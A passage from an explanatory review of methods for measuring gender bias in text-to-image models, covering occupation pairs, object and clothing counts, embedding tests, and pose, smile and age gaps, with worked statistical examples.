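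The program could also shift the gender balance of groups. For prompts about several people, the researchers counted every detected face, an average of three to four per picture. Without a search, 39% of the faces were female. Searching for women raised this to 49%, and searching for men lowered it to 22%.

### The CEO and the assistant in one picture

A count of faces in a group still doesn't show who has which role, so Wan and Chang designed their two-person test to measure this. They took 20 occupations that are stereotypically male, such as CEO, cook and sheriff, and 20 that are stereotypically female, such as assistant, nurse and librarian. Each prompt asks for one person from each list, one on the left and one on the right. Using every combination in both orders gives 800 prompts. For comparison, they also asked for each of the 40 occupations alone, three times.

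The study tested only DALL-E 3, because the Stable Diffusion model it tried usually failed to draw the two people. Three annotators judged each person's appearance. The stereotype score runs from −100, if nobody fits the stereotype for their job, to 100, if everybody does.

The score was only 10 for people alone, compared with 47 for pairs, because the scores for the two types of job partly offset each other. Alone, the stereotypically female jobs scored 50 and the stereotypically male ones −30, which average to 10. The table shows the scores as the percentage of people who looked like women.

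| Occupations | Alone | In a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 65% | 25% |
| Stereotypically female | 75% | 73% |
| All | 70% | 49% |

When DALL-E 3 drew one person, it drew mostly women, whatever the job. Its stereotype score was low because the women in male-typed jobs cancel out those in female-typed jobs. A model that drew only women would score exactly 0. When it drew two people, almost exactly half of the people were women overall, but the women were concentrated in female-typed jobs.

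Nearly all of the change comes from the male-typed jobs. Two of the three CEOs drawn alone were women, compared with 12 of the 40 drawn in pairs. Two of the three cooks drawn alone were women, compared with 15 of the 40 in pairs. Three pictures are far too few to judge a single job, but the margin of error for all 60 solo pictures of male-typed jobs is about 12 points, much less than the 40-point drop.

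A single-person test would miss this effect even with perfect labels, and so would a total count of women and men in the pairs. The measurement has to link each gender to a role. Like CLIP-Enhance, the filter that Girrbach and colleagues applied is unsuitable here, because it would delete every picture of a male CEO with a female assistant. Some automatic labels are also unreliable for pairs. On solo pictures, the question-answering model BLIP's labels closely matched people's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), but its kappa fell to 0.06 when it was asked about the person on the left or right. FairFace, which classifies individual faces, reached 0.89 on the pairs.

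Wan and Chang also tested differences in rank within the same line of work, such as an accounting manager beside an assistant. In 216 pictures of pairs, women held 40% of the senior roles and 59% of the junior ones. When people were drawn alone, women held 64% and 69%, respectively. The gap between ranks, and with it the score, grew from about 5 points for people alone to 19 for pairs, a smaller effect than for occupations.

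The design does not establish the cause. Every pair combines a male-typed role with a female-typed one, so the contrast might push the model towards the stereotype. Or DALL-E 3 might draw fewer women whenever a second person is present. Pictures of two CEOs, or of a CEO and a sheriff, would separate these explanations. If women remained common in those pictures, the contrast with the assistant would be the more likely cause.

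## How do metrics detect gender bias in objects, background and layout?

To test whether objects, background and layout change with a person's gender, researchers generate images from paired prompts, such as "A man holding an item" and "A woman holding an item", and compare everything in the images except the person. Counting the women and men in the images doesn't reveal these differences.

The prompt states the person's gender, so the method does not have to infer it from the image. This avoids the errors of gender classifiers and works even when the face is hidden, as long as the model generates a person of the stated gender.

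A single pair is weak evidence of gender bias, because replacing any word changes the numbers that guide the generation. Swapping "person" for "human" might also turn a guitar into a violin. Researchers therefore look for differences that recur across many pairs. A pair of neutral words would be a useful control, since it would show how much pictures change for reasons unrelated to gender.

### A worked example with ties

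Suppose a researcher runs 100 pairs, and an object detector finds a tie in 40 of the masculine images (those from prompts with "man") and 10 of the feminine ones. The object bias score, which Wu and colleagues use in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, is

bias score = M / (M + (number of masculine images / number of feminine images) × F),

where M and F are the object's counts in the masculine and feminine images. Here the two sets are the same size, so the score is 40/(40 + 10) = 0.80. A score of 1 means that the object appears only with masculine prompts, 0 means only with feminine prompts, and 0.5 means no lean.

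The chi-square test checks whether chance could explain the difference. If gender made no difference, the 50 images with ties would split 25 to 25, and the 150 without ties would split 75 to 75. The statistic adds up the squared distances from these expected numbers, each divided by the expected number:

(40 − 25)²/25 + (10 − 25)²/25 + (60 − 75)²/75 + (90 − 75)²/75 = 9 + 9 + 3 + 3 = 24.

Chance would produce a value this large about once in a million tries.

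The score measures how unevenly an object is split between masculine and feminine images, while the chi-square test measures whether chance could explain the split. If ties appear in 4 masculine images and 1 feminine image, the score is still 0.80, but the chi-square statistic is only 1.8, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 18% of the time.

The standard test also treats all 200 images as unrelated, although each pair shares a seed. McNemar's test, which is designed for pairs, uses only the pairs where one image has a tie and the other doesn't. Its statistic here would be between 18 and 30, depending on how often both images in a pair have ties. The choice of test makes no practical difference in this example, but it could for rarer objects.

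### Holding an item

*Analysing Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models using Object Detection* (Mannering, 2023) used prompts that mention an object without naming it, so the model has to choose one. The 50 templates include "Things owned by a" followed by "man", "woman", "boy" or "girl". Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DALL-E mini each made five images per prompt, or 1,000 per model. The detector YOLOv3 then counted the objects. The table shows some results for Stable Diffusion.

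| Object | Male prompts | Female prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | 38 | 5 |
| Handbag | 7 | 25 |
| Bicycle | 9 | 0 |
| Baseball bat | 7 | 1 |
| Knife | 6 | 2 |
| Bowl | 3 | 9 |
| Cup | 2 | 7 |
| Bottle | 1 | 5 |

The results for ties and handbags are clear. Mannering also asks whether the bowls, cups and bottles mean that Stable Diffusion shows women in domestic settings more often. Those three objects appeared 21 times with female prompts and 6 times with male ones. But adding knives, forks, spoons and wine glasses makes the split 26 to 15. Chance could produce a gap that large about 12% of the time, so the evidence for a domestic pattern is weak.

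Mannering ran a chi-square test over all the objects together and used its p-value as a measure of bias, with a higher value meaning less bias. The p-value was 0.000009 for Stable Diffusion and 0.04 for DALL-E mini. But a p-value also depends on the amount of data, and the detector found 459 objects other than people in Stable Diffusion's images and 160 in DALL-E mini's, so comparing the p-values doesn't show which model is more biased. Mannering notes that the number of objects might explain the difference, but also suggests that OpenAI's efforts to reduce bias in DALL-E might explain it. The second explanation doesn't work, because a separate team built DALL-E mini.

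Repeating the test on the published counts without neckties gives a p-value of about 0.005 for Stable Diffusion and 0.6 for DALL-E mini. These values are approximate because most objects appear only a few times. Still, they suggest that Stable Diffusion's differences extend to other objects, while neckties account for almost all of the difference the test could detect in DALL-E mini.

### Is the default person a man?

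Wu and colleagues added a third, neutral version of each prompt. They took captions from four image-caption datasets (GCC, COCO, TextCaps and Flickr30k) and kept those that contained "person" or "people" but no other word for a human. They replaced that word with "woman" or "women" for the feminine version and "man" or "men" for the masculine one. They also had ChatGPT write prompts about professions, such as an ecologist studying a forest, and added "female" or "male" before the job title. The captions and profession prompts together gave 72,996 sets of three prompts, from which they generated about 234,000 images with each of three versions of Stable Diffusion.

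They compared the neutral version with each gendered version at three stages: the prompt's text embedding, the list of numbers that the model holds after the last step of removing noise and then turns into a picture, and the finished image. At the first two stages, they took the cosine similarity of the two versions and averaged it over all the sets.

The study used six measures to compare the finished images. One, structural similarity (SSIM), compares the same small areas of two pictures, so it responds to changes in layout. Others compare embeddings from the neural networks ResNet, CLIP and DINO, which capture more of the content. The study also compared the lists of objects detected in each image. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 2.0 on the GCC captions.

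| What they compared | Neutral and feminine | Neutral and masculine |
|---|---|---|
| Text embedding of the prompt | 0.980 | 0.982 |
| Numbers after the last noise-removal step | 0.767 | 0.790 |
| Image, structural similarity | 0.543 | 0.571 |
| Image, ResNet | 0.847 | 0.864 |
| Image, CLIP | 0.797 | 0.817 |
| Image, DINO | 0.545 | 0.581 |
| Detected objects | 0.382 | 0.425 |

The neutral version is closer to the masculine one than to the feminine one in every row, which Wu and colleagues summarise as "person = man". To check that the result didn't depend on the random seed, they ran one caption, about a person watching falling balloons, with 1,000 seeds. The neutral images were again closer to the masculine ones (DINO similarity 0.625) than to the feminine ones (0.557).

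Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) extended the study in *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion* and reported results for all five prompt sets. They describe the trend as consistent across all models and datasets, but in their table the neutral images are closer to the masculine ones in 83 of the 90 image comparisons. Six of the seven exceptions are the CLIP comparisons for COCO and Flickr30k, where the neutral images are slightly closer to the feminine ones for all three models. These two datasets supply 93% of the prompts, so averaging the CLIP results over all the prompts would reverse the finding, although the other measures mostly support it.

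The similarities also don't show why the neutral images are closer to the masculine ones. If the model draws a man for most prompts with "person", the neutral images will resemble the masculine ones even if gender has no effect on the background. The object lists have the same problem because they include clothing. Covering the figures and comparing only the backgrounds would separate the two explanations, as would first sorting the neutral images by perceived gender.

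Wu and colleagues conclude that the bias originates in the text embedding, and they advise developers to correct it first. The results for the profession prompts suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, the text embeddings of the neutral prompts were almost equally close to those of the feminine and masculine prompts (0.85784 and 0.85783), yet the neutral images were closer to the masculine images than to the feminine ones (0.556 compared with 0.537 on DINO). An average similarity could miss a difference in the embeddings that affects the images, but these results don't show that correcting the text embedding would remove the gap.

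### Objects that the prompt doesn't mention

Wu and colleagues used three programs to find the objects. The first named what was likely to be in the picture, the second drew boxes around those things and the third traced their outlines. Chi-square tests showed differences between the masculine, feminine and neutral images for every model and prompt set (p < 0.00001).

Some of the bias scores for Stable Diffusion 2.0 on the Flickr30k captions were:

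- suspenders 1, baseball team 0.91, skateboarder 0.89 and golfer 0.86
- cotton candy 0.31, child 0.31, meal 0.25, salad 0.22 and family 0.11

A score of 0.31 for children means that they appeared a little more than twice as often with feminine prompts as with masculine ones. A score of 0.11 for families means that they appeared about eight times as often with feminine prompts.

Several of these "objects" are people or parts of their appearance, and other lists include beards, ponytails and smiles. Wu and colleagues mention removing words such as "woman" and "man" from their lists of the most common objects, but they don't mention removing them from the chi-square tests. If those words stayed in the tests, the gendered figure itself would account for part of the difference.

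The detector can also mislabel objects. On the TextCaps captions, cocktail dresses had a bias score of 1, which would mean that only men wore them. More likely, the detector labeled some kind of men's formal wear as a dress. In a check of 100 images, Wu and colleagues found that the detector rarely reported something that people couldn't see, but it missed 10 women, 7 streets and other things. They didn't check whether it misses more objects in pictures of one gender than the other.

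Wu and colleagues next sorted the objects by their connection to the prompt. Stable Diffusion links words to regions of the picture through a mechanism called cross-attention, and these links can be turned into a map for each word. They counted an object as "guided" if a word's map covered at least 70% of it. For people they used 25%, because the map for a word like "woman" may cover only her face. They then divided both guided and unguided objects by whether the prompt names them, which gives four groups. A fifth group contains words that match nothing the detector found.

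| Group | Named in the prompt | Linked to a word's region | Examples | Difference by gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly guided | Yes | Yes | Guitar, umbrella | Only in COCO |
| Implicitly guided | No | Yes | A basket at a picnic, a shirt | In every set |
| Explicitly independent | Yes | No | Park, church | Only in COCO |
| Implicitly independent | No | No | Grass, trees | In every set |
| Hidden | Yes | Not detected | Daytime, game | None found |

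Most of the variety in a picture comes from things the prompt doesn't mention. For the GCC captions, the implicitly guided group contained 1,059 different objects, while the explicitly guided group contained only 155. Wu and colleagues infer that the model follows the prompt equally well for both genders but uses gender to fill in the rest. They therefore advise users to name more of the objects they want.

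The first half of that inference is less secure than the second. All three versions of a caption name the same things, which keeps the counts for named objects close together, so a test that treats the images as unrelated will tend to miss small differences. The test did find differences in COCO, which has three times as many captions as the next largest set, so the other sets may be too small for the test to detect differences.

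Some of the evidence on backgrounds is also weak. In the GCC images, dirt fields scored 0.17 and stone buildings scored 1. The analysis kept any object that appeared at least five times with one of the prompt versions, so a score of 0.17 could come from just one masculine and five feminine detections. Chance alone would split six detections at least that unevenly 22% of the time. The scores for clothing and sports are more convincing because similar results recur across models and captions.

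### A man in a dress

Clothing is the subject of Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models*. They argue that nobody should infer a person's gender from appearance. Their metric, GEP, asks instead how often 15 items, such as boots, a suit or a mask, appear with "A woman" and with "A man" in the prompt:

GEP = (|d₁| + |d₂| + … + |d₁₅|) / 15,

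where each d is the share of feminine images with the item minus the share of masculine images with it. In the tie example, d is 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30. The full list of differences shows which items differ and in which direction, while the score summarises their size.

Zhang and colleagues combined the gender words with 16 situations, such as "riding a horse" and "sitting at a table". The prompt didn't mention clothes in one setting and named an item in the other, as in "A man in boots standing on a skateboard". A majority vote of three crowdworkers determined whether each image showed the item.

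| Model | GEP, no clothes named | GEP, item named |
|---|---|---|
| CogView2 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| DALL-E 2 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

When the prompt didn't mention clothes, each model made only 80 images per gender. With so few images, chance alone would give a score of roughly 0.02 to 0.03, so CogView2's score is not evidence of a gender difference. Zhang and colleagues add that CogView2's images were poor and showed fewer recognisable clothes, which also lowers the score. Stable Diffusion's largest difference was for suits, which were 16 percentage points more common with masculine prompts.

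Naming the item made most of the differences larger. Stable Diffusion drew the requested tie 35 percentage points less often for women than for men. DALL-E 2 drew the requested dress for 99% of women and 11% of men. Without the dress, DALL-E 2's score would fall from 0.12 to 0.06.

Given these results, the advice to name more objects may work for a guitar or an umbrella, but naming a piece of clothing doesn't ensure that the model draws it equally often for both genders.

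Zhang and colleagues also automated the check. Plain CLIP similarity worked badly because it varies with gender as well as clothing. For jeans, the gap in similarity between women and men wearing them was about a third as large as the gap between pictures with and without jeans. The team therefore trained small classifiers on sentences that did or didn't mention an item, and applied them to the images' CLIP embeddings. The classifiers' scores ranked the six combinations of model and setting in the same order as the human labels.

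### Comparing pictures without listing objects

Object lists miss differences in colour, style and anything else the detector has no label for. Embeddings can capture these differences. *T2IAT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adapts the implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link pairs of ideas, to generated images. The method also works for images with no people or several people.

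Their test needs two subjects, such as science and the arts. The model generates neutral images for each ("a person studying science") as well as masculine and feminine ones. For one neutral image x, the association is

A(x) = average cos(x, masculine images) − average cos(x, feminine images).

A positive value means that the picture is closer to the masculine images. The final score is the difference between the two subjects:

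S = average A(x) for science − average A(x) for the arts.

For example, if neutral science images have an average similarity of 0.80 to the masculine images and 0.77 to the feminine ones, their association is 0.03. If the averages for neutral arts images are 0.79 and 0.78, their association is 0.01, and S is 0.02. To check whether the score could be due to chance, Wang and colleagues shuffled the images between the two subjects 1,000 times and counted how often the shuffled score was larger. They also divided the score by the spread of the individual associations to get an effect size.

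| Test on Stable Diffusion 2.1 | S | p-value | Effect size | Judged more male by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and arts | 0.019 | 0.200 | 0.19 | 75% and 30% |
| Career and family | 0.026 | below 0.001 | 0.64 | 75% and 40% |

By this test, the model associates men more with careers than with families, but it shows no reliable difference between science and the arts. The last column comes from students who looked at 20 neutral images per subject and chose the gender that seemed more associated with each image. Their choices differed more between science and the arts (45 points) than between career and family (35 points), the reverse of the embedding result. With so few images, neither order is certain, but the lack of a significant score is only weak evidence that the model has no science stereotype.

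A score of 0 also doesn't mean the model treats women and men equally. If it drew only men for both science and the arts, the two associations could cancel out. The association for each subject should therefore appear beside the final score.

Even a single association is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues found no clear gender lean for chefs, but most of the chefs counted in images from other versions of Stable Diffusion were men. Differences between the models could explain this, but an average similarity can also hide a majority that a viewer would easily see. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that CLIP may add its own biases.

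A similarity score also doesn't say what differs. A gap of 0.02 could come from a beard, a darker room or a microscope. TIBET, the tool by Chinchure and colleagues, addresses this by comparing words. A language model suggests ways in which a prompt might produce biased images, such as gender or age, and writes an altered prompt for each alternative. The image model makes 48 pictures per prompt, and a question-answering model describes them. TIBET then counts the words in the answers and compares the counts:

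similarity = sum of the smaller counts / sum of the larger counts.

Suppose the descriptions of 48 pictures of "a chef" and of its two altered versions contain these words:

| Word | "A chef" | "A male chef" | "A female chef" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 40 | 48 | 0 |
| Woman | 8 | 0 | 48 |
| Knife | 20 | 24 | 8 |

The similarity to the male version is (40 + 0 + 20)/(48 + 8 + 24) = 0.75. For the female version, it is (0 + 8 + 8)/(40 + 48 + 20) = 0.15. TIBET measures how unevenly these similarities are spread, on a scale from 0 to 1. With only two alternatives, the score is the difference between their similarities, here 0.60. The score doesn't show the direction of the bias, but the table does, along with the fact that knives appear less often with female chefs.

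TIBET can use CLIP similarities instead of word counts, but Chinchure and colleagues point out that this version explains less. The word counts depend on the questions, so if no question leads the question-answering model to mention knives, the counts will not show a difference in how often knives appear.

### When does a difference matter?

Not every difference is harmful, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge with their example of dresses and kitchens. Zhang and colleagues call their results "differences" instead of "bias" for the same reason. They also had no data on how often real women and men wear each item, so they couldn't tell whether the models exaggerate them. But they argue that the differences are still worth measuring, because generated pictures become part of the culture and can reinforce the idea that men wear suits and women wear dresses.

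This is a good reason to measure individual objects, but not to treat a total score as a measure of harm. GEP gives a dress the same weight as a uniform, and a chi-square test over all objects doesn't distinguish suspenders from kitchenware. Chinchure and colleagues separate societal biases, such as drawing programmers as men, from incidental correlations, such as giving them glasses, yet TIBET scores both the same way. An auditor who cares about stereotypes should choose the objects that matter before running the test and report each one separately.

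Another response is to measure a consequence that is harder to defend, such as a safety filter that blocks more pictures of women. According to the 2024 survey by Wu and colleagues, Garcia and colleagues tested this by generating images from the captions of existing photographs and running Stable Diffusion's safety checker on the generated images. They then compared how often the checker labelled images unsafe for each gender recorded for the people in the original photographs.

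Suppose the checker flags 30 of 1,000 images based on photographs of women and 10 of 1,000 based on photographs of men. Users would lose three times as many images based on photographs of women, whatever the cause. The generator might be adding nudity to pictures of women, or the checker might be stricter with harmless pictures of them. These faults need different repairs, and people would have to look at the flagged images to tell which is present. The captions could also differ, for instance because more of the women were photographed on a beach. Generating images from paired versions of each caption would rule out that explanation.

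Lee and colleagues' test controls the wording by changing only the gender words in a caption, then measures how well the images match it. If the match gets worse when "man" becomes "woman" in a caption about a baseball player, the model may have left out the bat or drawn a man anyway. Either error would be a failure to follow the caption, regardless of one's views on gender roles.

The automatic version of this test uses CLIP to judge the match, but Zhang and colleagues' result for jeans shows that gender can affect CLIP's similarity scores even when the clothing is the same. A small drop in the CLIP score could therefore come from CLIP itself. When CLIP scores and Lee and colleagues' human ratings disagree, the human ratings are better evidence.

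## How is the way a man or a woman is shown measured?

Depiction bias is a difference in how a model shows men and women when the prompt specifies the gender. For example, a model can give a woman chef the right kitchen and pans but show her smiling at the camera, while the man in the paired picture cooks. Comparing objects and backgrounds would miss much of this bias, because it appears in faces, postures and actions. The first studies used portraits, where a program can easily measure a smile or the angle of a head.

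### Smiles and tilted heads

*Smiling Women Pitching Down* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2023) audited 15,300 DALL-E 2 images of 153 occupations. Women were more likely than men to be shown smiling and to have their heads pitched downwards. Both differences were larger in female-dominated occupations than in male-dominated ones, and larger in DALL-E 2 than in Google Images.

Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Generative AI*, found a similar pattern in about 8,000 portraits from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2. Each prompt was "A portrait of" followed by one of 1,016 occupations. They used the program Face++ to estimate gender, smile, emotion and age from each face. The women looked younger and happier than the men, who looked more neutral and angrier.

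Neither study named a gender in the prompt, so a program or person had to judge it from the picture. Errors in that judgment can create an apparent difference in smiling where none exists. Suppose 100 pictures show women and 100 show men, and half of each group smile. A classifier labels everyone correctly except for 20 of the 50 unsmiling women, whom it labels as men. Of the 80 people labeled as women, 50 smile (63%), while of the 120 labeled as men, 50 smile (42%). Doh and colleagues found errors of this kind in two other classifiers, and in the test by Lyu and colleagues, Face++ labeled only 77% of women correctly.

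Differences in occupation can also distort the comparison. *The Digital Mirror* (2025), which grouped occupations by Finnish workforce statistics, found that DALL-E 3 drew only 39 women, 29 of them in occupations where women hold more than 90% of the jobs. Comparing all the women with all the men in such a set would largely compare nurses with people in other jobs.

Naming the gender in the prompt avoids both problems. In *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) prompted DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL for a "color portrait photograph" of a man or a woman, without naming an occupation. They collected 768 pictures in two rounds four weeks apart. They chose three cues that earlier research links to low status or to being seen as a body more than a mind: smiling, tilting the head sideways and having a face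 that fills less of the picture.

One study measured how strongly the smiling people smiled, using the angle between the corners of the mouth and its centre. The original plan was to count smiles, but everyone in DALL-E 3's pictures smiled, as did 97% of the people in Stable Diffusion's, and only two people did in Midjourney's.

| Cue | Women | Men | Models with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
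| Curve of the lips, smiling faces only | 16.6° | 14.0° | DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL together |
| Sideways tilt of the head | 7.7° | 5.6° | DALL-E 3, and slightly in Stable Diffusion XL |
| Face as a share of the picture | 10% | 13% | DALL-E 3 and Midjourney |

The gap in smiling is large, at about 0.8 standard deviations, but the researchers chose this measure after seeing the pictures. The gap in head tilt is smaller, at 0.35 standard deviations, and few viewers would notice the two-degree difference in a single pair of pictures. The head tilt result also does not replicate Sun and colleagues' result, because leaning the head sideways and pointing it down are different poses.

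Weinmann and colleagues also counted women and men in 576 other portraits whose prompts named no gender. Stable Diffusion XL drew a woman in 56 of 64 pictures of "a person" and in none of 64 pictures of "a competent person". A model can therefore draw mostly women for one prompt and none for another, and still draw women with broader smiles than men when the prompt specifies the gender.

### Finding the cues before comparing the genders

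All these researchers chose their cues in advance, as Zhang and colleagues did with their 15 items of clothing. A fixed list can't reveal a difference that nobody thought to include. Chakraborty and colleagues designed their audit, POSE, to find the cues in the pictures themselves. It has four steps:

1. The image model makes pictures from paired prompts, such as "A realistic photograph of a woman working as" a chef and the same prompt with "man".
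2. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash describes each picture under the eight headings listed earlier, such as gaze, body and activity. Its instructions are to write "the person" and never to mention gender, age, attractiveness or competence. A program then strips out any gendered words that remain.
3. The program groups similar phrases into concepts, such as "holding a tool", and keeps those that appear in at least 8% of either gender's pictures for an occupation. This gives 533 to 599 concepts per image model. The researchers fix the list before they compare women with men, so they can't pick concepts because of the gaps they show.
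4. Gemini answers yes or no for every concept in every picture, because a free description might leave out something that is visible.

The researchers exclude hair length, facial hair and make-up, reasoning that a model uses these to show the man or woman requested. This is easier to defend for a beard than for lipstick, because someone who asks for a woman mechanic hasn't asked for lipstick.

Even when told not to mention gender, Gemini could still describe the same stance as "posing" in a woman and "standing ready" in a man. Chakraborty and colleagues used no human annotators but checked Gemini's output with other tools. One program located objects and wrists, and counted an object as held if a wrist lay inside the box around it. Its results matched Gemini's on 81% of images. Measured head angles also matched Gemini's output well. Torso angles didn't, partly because the hips were often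 out of frame, so the researchers don't use leaning over the work as evidence.

### Subtracting the gap that exists without a job

For each concept and occupation, a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. The paired gap is

paired gap = average over all seeds of (woman's answer − man's answer).

A negative gap means that the concept appears more often with men. To find out how much of it comes from the occupation, Chakraborty and colleagues also generated pictures from "A realistic photograph of a man" and the same prompt with "woman". They then subtracted:

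role-specific gap = paired gap with the occupation − paired gap without it.

Here is an example with invented numbers. In 50 pairs of chefs, only the man is cooking in 21 pairs, only the woman is cooking in 6, and both or neither are cooking in the other 23. The paired gap for "performing a task" is (6 − 21)/50 = −0.30. In 50 pairs without an occupation, only the man is performing a task in 3 pairs and only the woman in 2, so the gap is −0.02. The role-specific gap is −0.30 − (−0.02) = −0.28.

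To check whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers redraw the seeds at random many times and recalculate the gap each time. They call the gap role-specific if the middle 95% of these values excludes zero. In the example, the margin would be roughly 0.2 either way, so a gap of −0.28 would qualify, but one half that size would not.

The subtraction can also mislead. Suppose 31 of 50 women and no men have bare shoulders in the pictures without an occupation, and nobody does among the chefs. The role-specific gap is 0 − 0.62 = −0.62, more than twice the size of the figure for cooking, although the chefs' shoulders show no gender difference. The gap is large because the chef's jacket removed a difference, which a reader can only see if the paired gaps are reported along with the result of the subtraction.

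### Men work and women pose

Chakraborty and colleagues applied POSE to Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and PixArt-Σ. They chose 20 occupations, from electricians (2.9% women in the United States) to hairdressers (92.1%), and made 50 pairs for each occupation and model to find and compare the concepts.

In all four models, women were less often performing a task or looking down at their work, and more often idle, posing or framed as in a portrait. Men more often had the tools of the job, such as a hose, a mop or a judge's gavel. They also more often wore watches and glasses, which no prompt mentioned. Women smiled more and furrowed their brows less. With all occupations combined, none of these gaps changed direction between models.

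The size of the gap in activity is less certain than its direction. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered the same questions for a sample of Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures. Women were performing a task 6 percentage points less often than men by Gemini's answers, and 19 points less often by Claude's. The sample had only 200 unaltered pairs, so 6 points could be close to the margin of error. Both gaps are also far smaller than they would be if every man were working and every woman posing, which is the impression a few selected pairs can give.

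Gaps between women and men in activity, posing and head position appeared only when the prompt named an occupation, not in plain portraits. Bare shoulders were about 60 percentage points more common among women than men in the plain portraits, but work clothes removed this difference in the occupation images. Gaps in smiling, jewellery and age appeared in both settings.

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the role, not gender alone, produces the difference in posture. For activity and posing, this is partly built into the test. They acknowledge that those gaps are zero "by construction" in plain portraits, since a person without a task can't be shown performing it. The result shows that a model depicts women and men differently when they have a task, but not that the task has to be part of an occupation. Paired prompts for a man and a woman assembling a shelf at home would test that.

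The meaning of a lowered head also depends on the rest of the picture. In Sun and colleagues' pictures, more women than men had lowered heads, and the title of their paper presents this as part of a stereotype. In POSE, men looked down more often than women because they were looking at their work. These results don't contradict each other, since the studies used different models and different methods of identifying gender. But a lowered head can suggest either deference or concentration, and a close-up may not show which.

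### Younger women in 79 of 80 comparisons

Age is the most consistent difference in POSE. The women looked younger than the men in 79 of 80 comparisons (20 occupations in each of four models). The average gap ranged from 1.8 years in one model to 9.1 in PixArt-Σ, where female janitors looked almost 24 years younger than male ones. In the other three models, the gap was wider in better-paid occupations, such as law and medicine.

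*Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients by artificial intelligence* also reports that women looked younger than men in pictures of patients with one of 15 stigmatised diseases, from all four generators tested (Adobe, Bing, Meta and Midjourney). Differences in expression were less consistent in these pictures, and Midjourney showed women as happy less often than men. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found the same age gap in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. They found no systematic age difference between women and men in the American workforce, so labour statistics do not justify making women look younger in generated images.

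The exact number of years is less reliable, because POSE estimates age with a program. According to *Biases in human perception of facial age are present and more exaggerated*, such programs are less accurate for women than for men, and for smiling faces than for neutral ones. Since the generated women smile more, some of the gap could be measurement error. The programs also tend to overestimate the age of young adults and underestimate the age of older adults, which would make a real gap look smaller.

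### One score for hundreds of cues

With more than 500 concepts, an auditor needs a summary. POSE gives each picture a stereotype score:

score = w₁ × z₁ + w₂ × z₂ + …

Each z is the picture's answer for one concept, put on a common scale. Each w is the average difference between women and men on that concept in the other 19 occupations, so a chef's picture plays no part in defining the stereotype that it is compared with. A higher score means that the picture looks more like the model's usual depiction of women. The final figure for a model is

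effect size = average of (woman's score − man's score) / standard deviation of those differences.

Chakraborty and colleagues calculate it separately for structure (activity, gaze, body, framing and objects) and presentation (expression, clothing and details such as jewellery). These results come from a second set of 50 pairs per occupation:

| Model | Structure | Presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.42 | 1.15 |
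| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.61 | 1.42 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.56 | 1.47 |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.83 | 1.59 |

Pairs of unrelated pictures showing the same gender score 0.00 on structure, so these gaps are not random variation. The paper emphasises posture and activity, but the effect is roughly two to three times as large for presentation, which includes the smiles that researchers had already measured in portraits.

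The structural gap tends to be wider in occupations with fewer women. Its rank correlation with women's share of the workforce is between −0.40 and −0.65, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, and is significant for three of the four models. Sun and colleagues found larger gaps in female-dominated occupations, but they measured smiles and head angles rather than tools and tasks. The findings may differ because the stereotype that women are friendly is strongest for receptionists, while the stereotype about who does the work is strongest for electricians.

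The models agree only weakly on which occupations are worst. Rank correlations between models range from 0.04 to 0.45, and with 20 occupations, chance alone would produce a correlation above 0.45 or below -0.45 about 5% of the time. Part of the disagreement is probably noise, since each occupation's effect size is estimated from 50 pairs and has a margin of error of almost 0.3. Even so, an auditor can't use one model's list of problem occupations for another model.

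Opposite differences can cancel out in this score, as they do in signed gender counts, so a reversed stereotype can look like a removed one. Suppose that women chefs and women janitors both perform a task 20 points less often than the men. Someone then alters the model, after which the women chefs work 30 points less often and the women janitors 30 points more often. These numbers are invented:

| | Before | After |
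|---|---|---|
| Chefs | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| Janitors | −0.20 | +0.30 |
| Average with signs | −0.20 | 0 |
| Average without signs | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The signed average suggests that the bias has gone, but the pictures now differ more by gender than before.

Fair Diffusion, which steers pictures towards or away from concepts that the user supplies, had a similar result. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, it cut the structural effect size from 0.42 to 0.02, but the sum of the role-specific gaps, ignoring their signs, rose to 129% of its original value. In one pair, for example, the woman janitor now mops while the man stands by.

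Chance inflates this unsigned sum, as it does absolute scores for gender counts. When Chakraborty and colleagues randomly flipped the sign of each pair's difference, the sum stayed well above zero. An unsigned result therefore needs to be reported with this chance level, and a signed result with the unsigned one.

The stereotype score can also miss a difference that is specific to one occupation, since its weights come from other occupations. In one example, the word "man" moved a hairdresser into a barbershop. The change is obvious in the picture, but barbershops carry little or no weight in a score based on chefs, pilots and lawyers.

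### Which cues fit in a close-up?

Most of these cues divide as in the earlier comparison of the two chefs. Smiles, perceived age, glasses and a sideways tilt of the head are clear in a close-up, while posture, held tools and activity need a full scene. Three other cues are harder to place:

| Cue | Close-up of a face | Full scene |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered head or eyes | Visible, but often without what the person is looking at | Visible together with the pan, patient or screen |
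| Bare shoulders | Usually outside the frame | Visible, but work clothes often cover them |
| Face as a share of the picture | Nearly fixed by the prompt | Free to vary |

Bare shoulders don't fit either column well. Measuring them requires a portrait wider than the face and without work clothes, so a tight headshot or a picture of someone at work could miss the difference.

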